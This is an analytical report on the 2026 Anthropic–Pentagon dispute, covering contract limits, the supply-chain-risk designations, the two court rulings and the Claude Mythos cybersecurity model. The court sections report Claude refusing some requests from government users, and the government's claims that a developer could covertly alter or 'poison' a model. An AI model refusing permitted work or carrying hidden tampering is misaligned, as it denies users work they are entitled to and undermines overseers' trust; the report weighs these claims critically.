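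This language contrasts with Hegseth's own remarks three days earlier, when he called the concerns understandable. But the ideological attacks had been building in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael had attacked Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic trains into its models, as an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". A limit on autonomous weapons is hard to describe as left-wing, since the government itself requires human control in some cases. The limit on surveillance has supporters and opponents in both parties.

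The department gave its security reasons afterward, in a four-page memo from Michael dated March 2. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4.

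The memo's technical claims were weak. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it. To update Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. In court, the government moved away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Michael had asked Anthropic for trust in the winter. By the summer, the government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, and its lawyers cited that lack of trust as the security risk.

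Michael's memo also shows that publicity mattered. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The terms at least concerned how the military could use Claude, but complaints to reporters have no obvious connection with whether software is safe to run.

### The Pentagon's best case

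The Pentagon's supporters have a better argument than the one in the memo. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It concludes that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or put conditions on it creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage.

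If a command spent a year building its planning software around Claude and training its officers to use it, Anthropic might then object to a campaign. The installed model would keep working, but the company could end the contract or refuse to supply the next version, and officers might hesitate over uses that their lawyers had approved. The military would have to plan around the company's views. If the campaign went wrong because of any resulting delay, the public would blame the president, not Amodei.

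The government's lawyers added that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its moral judgments. The department tests new models, but tests can miss a tendency that appears only in rare circumstances, a possibility Anthropic's own safety researchers take seriously. But the argument applies to every developer, including those whose politics the administration likes. The lawyers also said Anthropic might alter the model whatever its contract said, so signing the any-lawful-use clause would not have removed the risk.

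The accountability argument is a good reason to choose another supplier. The department knew about the restrictions when it bought Claude, it was free to stop buying, and Anthropic had offered to help it leave. But the argument does not support Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. Amodei gains no say over a war when an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude to write its payroll software. A government lawyer later told Lin, "I'm not aware of any authorities" for barring contractors from using Anthropic outside their defense work, according to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*.

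### What rival developers accepted

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand that Friday and announced OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement within hours. OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

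The contract let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and from "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. These limits mostly restated existing rules, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the law allowed. This is probably why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits but not Anthropic's.

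Researchers and policy experts criticized the deal, and OpenAI revised it on March 2. In the new text, the department agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The text specifically covered personal information bought from companies, the gap Amodei had complained about. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

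| | Anthropic's restrictions | OpenAI's agreement after March 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Technical control | None after delivery | Cloud only; OpenAI runs and updates its own filters |
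| Company staff | No supervision of use; response to feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop" |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It has a good case on enforcement, since a filter, unlike a contract term, can stop a request. Its written limits are less secure. The surveillance clause covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" monitoring, so it may not cover the accidental collection that worried Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, but the published sentence on weapons doesn't include that condition, and only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date. This became more important in June, when Trump ordered an update to that directive.

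OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on the device, which its cloud-only agreement does not allow. The argument is persuasive for a drone that loses its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection or a system that chooses targets in a data center and sends them to the weapon.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic. In his memo, Michael objected to a supplier that might change a system in the middle of a war. Anthropic had no way to do that, but OpenAI kept the right to run and update the filters around its models. The Pentagon either trusted OpenAI much more or cared less about technical control than about a supplier's public refusal. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer other developers the same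 terms.

In a message to his staff on February 27, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater" and called much of the messaging about the deal "straight up lies". He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The message leaked on March 4, a day after the designation, so it can't have contributed to that decision, although the government later cited it in court.

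By June the department was also testing Google's and xAI's models, alongside OpenAI's, as possible replacements for Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January strategy required every AI contract to include a clause allowing any lawful use, so Google and xAI presumably accepted one. His remark on February 24 about suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that the two companies negotiated fewer exceptions, or none.

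Michael held stock in xAI, one of these rivals, and had other AI investments, according to disclosures reported by The Next Web. An official should not own shares in a competitor of the company he is negotiating with. But Michael's holdings do not explain the policy, which Hegseth had ordered for the whole department and Trump enforced for the whole government.

### Agencies, customers and employees

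Civilian agencies that had not been part of the argument over weapons quickly restricted their use of Claude. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform and said it rejected "attempts to politicize" national security work. The Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and others canceled or blocked access within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and the nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that relied on it.

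The direct loss to Anthropic was modest. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 2 percent of the $7 billion in annual sales Anthropic already had in October 2025. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was the larger threat. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if the orders stood in full, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026.

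These estimates come from Anthropic as the plaintiff, which had reason to present larger losses in court than in public. The day after the letter arrived, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected because the designation covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. The court estimates and Amodei's statement can both be true, since the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Lin suspended the orders on March 26, so the larger estimate was never fully tested.

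Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic more openly than their employers did. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter during the dispute, according to Townhall. Thirty-eight AI workers told Lin's court that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology's dangers. Trade associations for government contractors reported frozen partnerships and canceled contracts, and feared that their own members could be punished next.

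The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic in the parallel appeal in Washington, D.C., by the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians, among others. These supporters do not look like a left-wing coalition. Some may have cared mainly about whether the government is allowed to blacklist a company that argues with it, and little about Anthropic's two restrictions.

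The law requires the secretary to notify the relevant congressional committees when excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk, and Hegseth sent letters to several of them. The same law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The letters did not describe any such measures the department had considered, like buying from another supplier, so the committees had little basis for judging the decision.

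### Relations after the designation

Michael kept negotiating after the designation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The next day he announced on X that there was no active negotiation, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed talks. Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memo of two days earlier, because a contract cannot make a saboteur safe. The remaining differences over wording were evidently small, and some people close to Anthropic told Axios later that month that the sides had been within inches of a deal.

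On March 5 the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Other parts of the government soon became more open to working with the company. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed officials on it. Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, had begun using the model.

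By September, administration officials were publicly contradicting each other about Anthropic. A day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke about the company's status, Michael replied on X that it was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Lin had ruled against the government in late August, but a second designation, under a different law, remained in force. An appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

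Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth had ordered. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration and early use of other frontier models adapted for the military. The Pentagon finished withdrawing Claude more than a month after the deadline, according to the Spanish news report *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026). The delay supports Michael's point about dependence. It also means the military relied for more than seven months on a supplier it had officially called an unacceptable threat.

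On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider the September ruling. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

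## Two courts on the Anthropic blacklist

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026, because Hegseth had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts. It won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September. Both rulings can stand, since they concern different government orders, but the judges also disagreed about the facts. In both cases, the main statement of the Pentagon's reasons was a memo by Emil Michael. The San Francisco court found a pretext for punishing a critic, while the Washington court found "ample support" for a security decision.

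### Two laws, two definitions

Congress wrote the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 out of concern that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both concern "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
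| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Covered information technology products and the information on them |
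| Warning to the supplier | None required before exclusion | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay for an urgent national security interest |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

An American software company is plainly a "person". It is much harder to call one an "adversary", and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert", because a supplier can change how a product behaves without any ill will. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general word in that position by the specific ones before it. A judge who reads it narrowly will look for some sign of bad faith, while a broad reading can allow an open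 disagreement to count as a risk.

Under both laws, the secretary must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The exclusion covers work for the agency, but neither law lets the secretary forbid a contractor's private dealings with the supplier.

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), published the day Anthropic filed, explains that a supplier has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 notice in the D.C. Circuit. No other court may review the notice. Anthropic therefore went to a district court in California to challenge the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's post and Trump's order to all agencies. The judges had little precedent. An early analysis in Lawfare found that the only publicly reported use of either law before Anthropic's case was in September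 2025.

### The interim orders

Judge Rita Lin acted first, suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on March 26. A forum user reposted her full decision as *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on the morning of February 27, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier.

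On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that all three judges on the panel issued the order, including Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented. Such an order mostly compares the harm from waiting, so Henderson could join it in April and still find the designation unlawful in September.

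From that point the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but other agencies could not enforce Trump's ban. The D.C. Circuit promised a quick hearing and held it on May 19. In early June the Pentagon gave Anthropic its decision on the company's request for reconsideration. The court then combined a second petition, No. 26-1162, with the original, No. 26-1049.

### Judge Lin's ruling

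On August 27, Lin granted summary judgment in a 59-page order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Summary judgment means she found no factual dispute that needed a trial.

Lin first considered how little evidence the government had. Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and one business day later Michael wrote the only analysis behind it, a four-page memo. The only earlier document was a vendor's due diligence report dated February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found nothing in it to support the alleged risks. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth used one from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

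The government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, he dropped that claim in a second declaration and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now cited "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version of Claude.

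Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and the government gave her no evidence that its tests before installation were inadequate. The government had also begun auditing the Anthropic software it already used and did not claim to have found any tampering.

The remaining justification was "trust". Lin reasoned that many software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update if they wanted to. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked about a military operation and publicly explained why it refused the contract terms. If that were enough, she wrote, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found "too arrogant or difficult", and the limits Congress put in the law would mean nothing.

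#### Retaliation

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that the case involved only a contract and no speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had spoken publicly about how far the government should use AI in war and surveillance, which is a question of public concern even when it comes up in contract talks. For evidence of motive, she relied on statements by Trump and Hegseth attacking the company's ideology, and on Michael's listing of its conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

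The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly, not just that it could have. Lin found that it failed to show this, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm and nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. She also read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing. In her view, Michael was negotiating in good faith by email while his superiors were preparing a public punishment.

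The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. Anthropic announced its refusal and criticized the government's position in the same statement on February 26, so the punishment a day later could have been a response to either. The language of the posts and the memo is better evidence, because the officials complained about the publicity.

Governments have more freedom to react to speech when they act as an employer or a customer. Judges then apply the test from *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision about a teacher, and weigh the speaker's rights against the government's practical needs. Lin held that the test did not apply, because an ordinary customer may end a contract but does not order other companies to stop trading with the supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. At the hearing in July, she had asked whether the government could end a contract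 solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

#### Due process and the statute

A company has a right to be considered for government contracts, though not to receive them. Before officials take away that right and damage the company's reputation, the Constitution normally requires them to give it notice and hear its objections. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier concerning Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Anthropic saw the factual case against it only after it sued. Lin thought notice would have been useful because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about Anthropic's access to Claude. She found no emergency that excused the Pentagon from giving notice.

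Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had declared less intrusive measures unavailable without showing that anyone had considered them, and that his letters to Congress broke the law by not discussing such measures. She also held that his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was unlawful. The government no longer defended the ban but had declined to agree to an injunction against it.

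Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude, because the company had not shown a clear breach. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could give the same order for a lawful reason. She also dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only provisional steps.

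Lin canceled the designation and granted a permanent injunction. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and require future contracts to allow any lawful use. The government asked for seven days before the injunction took effect. Lin refused, noting that the government had been under her earlier order for five months and had not identified any harm.

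### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The court in Washington considered a narrower question, whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain under section 4713. On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it could. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the court denied both petitions.

#### Refusals by the model

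Katsas based much of his reasoning on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company disables the model for some tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, which Amodei has said gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas wrote that these built-in restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Courthouse News reported that the government cited refusals at the Pentagon and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

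This argument is better than the one in Michael's memo because it doesn't depend on a backdoor or a malicious company. Trained refusals are already in the model when Anthropic delivers it. Officers may not know what the model will refuse until it does, and they cannot remove a refusal the way they might delete a line of ordinary code.

The argument has two weaknesses. Anthropic's limit on making biological weapons is a poor example of interference with lawful military work because international law already bans such weapons, although the limit may hinder defensive research. More importantly, other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If refusals alone created a supply chain risk, the Pentagon would have grounds to exclude its other AI suppliers too.

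Katsas also relied on the recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. He wrote that the dispute left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended". If the Pentagon's doubts were reasonable, the dispute does distinguish Anthropic from its rivals.

#### Deference

How much judges should trust the secretary's assessment mattered at least as much as the facts. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao both doubted that a court could second-guess that assessment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Katsas's opinion treated weighing a new technology's risks as part of the secretary's job, according to the Clearinghouse.

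Deference is easy to defend here because judges know little about military software and an error could kill people. But nobody can fully inspect any large language model, as the government conceded in California, so Rao's point would support excluding all of them. A judge who accepts unpredictability as a reason to exclude one supplier still has to explain why the others may stay, and that explanation again depends on trust.

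#### The constitutional claims

Katsas rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic, given its reasons, and then let the company contest the decision. Section 4713 lets an agency postpone the notice and the response if the need is urgent, and the country was at war in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which weakened the case for urgency.

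On the First Amendment, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". The history supports him, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing the Pentagon's business.

#### The dissent

Judge Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. In May, she had said that "for the life of me" she could see no evidence of maliciousness, and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Courthouse News reported that she also said Congress had written the law to deal with hostile nations and other bad actors, and that Anthropic did not seem to be either.

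The Clearinghouse summarizes Henderson's dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not", because the printed wording matches the majority's position on the central question and contradicts what Henderson said in May.

### Where the judges part

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the two statutes. Only Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic meets the test in section 4713 but not the one in section 3252. But both laws refer to sabotage and malice, and critics of the September ruling think Katsas gave those words too little weight. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision even though Congress's own statements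 pointed to a different kind of threat.

The judges also drew different conclusions from the same refusals by Claude. Lin found that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, not one built for government work, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem once it learned of the refusals. Nothing in her record showed that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. Katsas counted refusals to government users as evidence of risk. Both descriptions can be accurate. An honest refusal that the supplier fixes on request hardly matters if the law is about sabotage, but it is central if the law is about whether a product will do what the user needs, and the fix then shows that the user depended on the supplier's cooperation.

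Lin and Katsas differed in the same way on the question about the overseas operation. Lin saw it as one executive's remark that led to no action, while Katsas thought it left commanders unsure of a tool they were using in combat.

Their findings on motive conflict less directly than they first seem to, because the judges focused on different kinds of speech. Katsas contrasted the refusal to sign with Anthropic's support for regulation, while Lin was mainly concerned with the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Officials may have cared nothing about Anthropic's views on regulation and been furious about the interviews and the published refusal. But Lin concluded that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the designation, and Katsas concluded that it did. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, so it is hard to see how both judges could be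 right about his reasons.

Much of the remaining difference between the rulings comes from the breadth of the measures each judge reviewed. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an attempt to make every military contractor boycott Anthropic, neither of which the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems. Katsas ruled on an exclusion from one department's supply chain, from which a punitive motive is harder to infer.

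#### Speech, contract term or hazard

These points reflect a disagreement about what a developer's safety limit is. Lin treated Anthropic's defense of its limits as speech, which the Pentagon could not punish, though it could refuse to buy on those terms. She treated the limits themselves as an ordinary bargaining position, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them after delivering the model.

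Katsas described the limit in two ways that don't fit together easily. In his First Amendment analysis, he treated it as a contract term, and a buyer may reject a supplier over a term without censoring anyone. In his statutory analysis, he treated it more like a hazard, a disposition inside the product that might make it fail at a bad moment. A signature would have solved a problem with the contract, but it would not have changed the model if the problem was Claude's training.

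The government could reply that Anthropic's refusal to sign was evidence about how it trained its models. A company that insists on a limit in its contract may be more likely to build the same limit into its model, and one that has promised all lawful uses has at least given the buyer something to enforce. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it applies to any developer with firm principles, whether or not it writes them into a contract. Treating a refusal as evidence may also lead developers to keep quiet about their limits, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about the models it buys.

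This part of the disagreement depends partly on an empirical question, whether a model's values make it unreliable. The Pentagon could study this by testing how often each supplier's model refuses lawful military requests. Neither court had such a comparison, so neither could tell whether Claude refused more often than the models that replaced it.

### The outside briefs

Katsas's opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters also included 149 former judges, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, the free-speech group FIRE, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Faith Family Technology Network.

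Technology companies raised practical objections through their trade associations. Four of these, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), filed together as Industry Trade Associations (2026). In the California case, associations of government contractors described "a compliance crisis" among members whose products already contained work done with Claude. These members did not know what they had to remove, and some would have to rebuild what they sold to the government.

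The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government. Joel Thayer, who wrote it, conceded more than the administration did. After the August ruling, he agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier that wants the benefits of working inside military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

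That objection is strongest against a company that conceals its limits until the military depends on it, which Anthropic had not done.

Commentators on the September ruling divided along similar lines. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed it as confirmation that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Lin had accepted that too, and the dispute was over whether the Pentagon could use a security label to drop such a supplier. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA warned that the ruling widened the kinds of conduct that count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. A supplier that declines a contract term must now consider that the government might treat the refusal as evidence of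 danger.

### What binds whom in December 2026

| Government measure | Legal position | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin's injunction bars the agencies it covers from carrying it out | Civilian agencies may use Claude, or choose another product for lawful reasons |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lin held it unlawful, and the government does not defend its legality | Contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon |
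| Section 3252 designation | Lin canceled it | Little, while the other designation lasts |
| Section 4713 designation | In force; the D.C. Circuit upheld it | The Pentagon excludes Claude from its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for it |

Anthropic is therefore still a supply chain risk under one law but not the other. The September ruling did not revive Trump's order or Hegseth's ban, because neither was before the D.C. Circuit.

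Contractors may go further than the law requires. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised them to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A company that uses Claude for its commercial customers but not for the Pentagon has to keep the two kinds of work separate and be able to prove it. For some, dropping Claude will be cheaper. The designation, which is lawful for now, could therefore give the Pentagon part of the effect of Hegseth's unlawful ban.

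The September decision is not yet final. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) noted that the panel delayed the effect of its ruling. The delay does little for Anthropic, and neither does the company's October 13 request for a rehearing by the full court, which was still pending in late November, because no court has ever suspended the section 4713 designation. If a majority of the active judges agree to rehear the case, they will normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion will continue unless they also suspend it. Morse predicted a rehearing based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. Either side could later ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

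In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. Lin's final judgment in August has since replaced the March order, so the government would have to appeal that judgment to overturn it. Federal rules allow 60 days to do so. Her injunction binds the agencies unless a higher court suspends or reverses it. The D.C. Circuit's view of Hegseth's motives does not bind the Ninth Circuit, though the government can cite it there.

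Congress could also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a pending defense bill would bar officials from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. This would settle the question that divided the judges if Congress applied the rule to both statutes. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked, but it would need evidence of something more than a refusal before it could designate that company a supply chain risk.

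## The White House turn to testing after Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, it announced a model whose abilities alarmed the Trump administration. Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025, but in June 2026 Trump invited developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and as a result its newest models were offline for almost three weeks.

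### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. Maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

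Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The same skill helps attackers and defenders, and Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as they could first. It also wanted time to build safeguards that would block the most dangerous uses.

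Many specialists accepted this reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that the danger came from general improvements in the model, not from special training in hacking, so any developer making similar progress could expect a similar result.

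Skeptics suspected that Anthropic's warnings were marketing, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Sacks had already accused the company of fear-mongering. Anthropic did have something to sell. Its partners, which included some of the world's largest technology companies, would pay for the model once their free credits ran out, and by June Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Skeptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several cybersecurity tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe.

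In June, the research group Epoch AI checked the charge against the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the comparisons in which the two models performed equally well had used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

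The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on record across 21 organizations was above its 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos did better than older tools.

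Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was not just hype, and this seems right. Anthropic's decision to limit access rests mainly on the model's ability to write exploits, for which there is good evidence. The announcement was probably also excellent advertising.

### The draft order and the canceled ceremony

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about Mythos, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order*. Around the end of April, the White House's cyber office met with technology companies and their trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Officials were also looking for ways to let agencies use Mythos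 despite the government's break with Anthropic.

In early May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements under Biden, so the government now had access to the main American developers. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further in a television interview on May 6, saying that models should be released "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", Goldman reported. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine without the Food and Drug Administration's approval, so Hassett was describing a licensing system, a stricter requirement than any Biden had imposed on AI.

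The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21, but Trump called it off at the last moment. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Sacks had left his White House post but still advised the president. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that the cancellation came after Sacks got involved, although Trump was not keen on the draft either.

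The leaked draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. Industry representatives had argued that this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic's release schedule supports their argument, since the company released Mythos 5 only 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, a shorter gap than the 90-day review.

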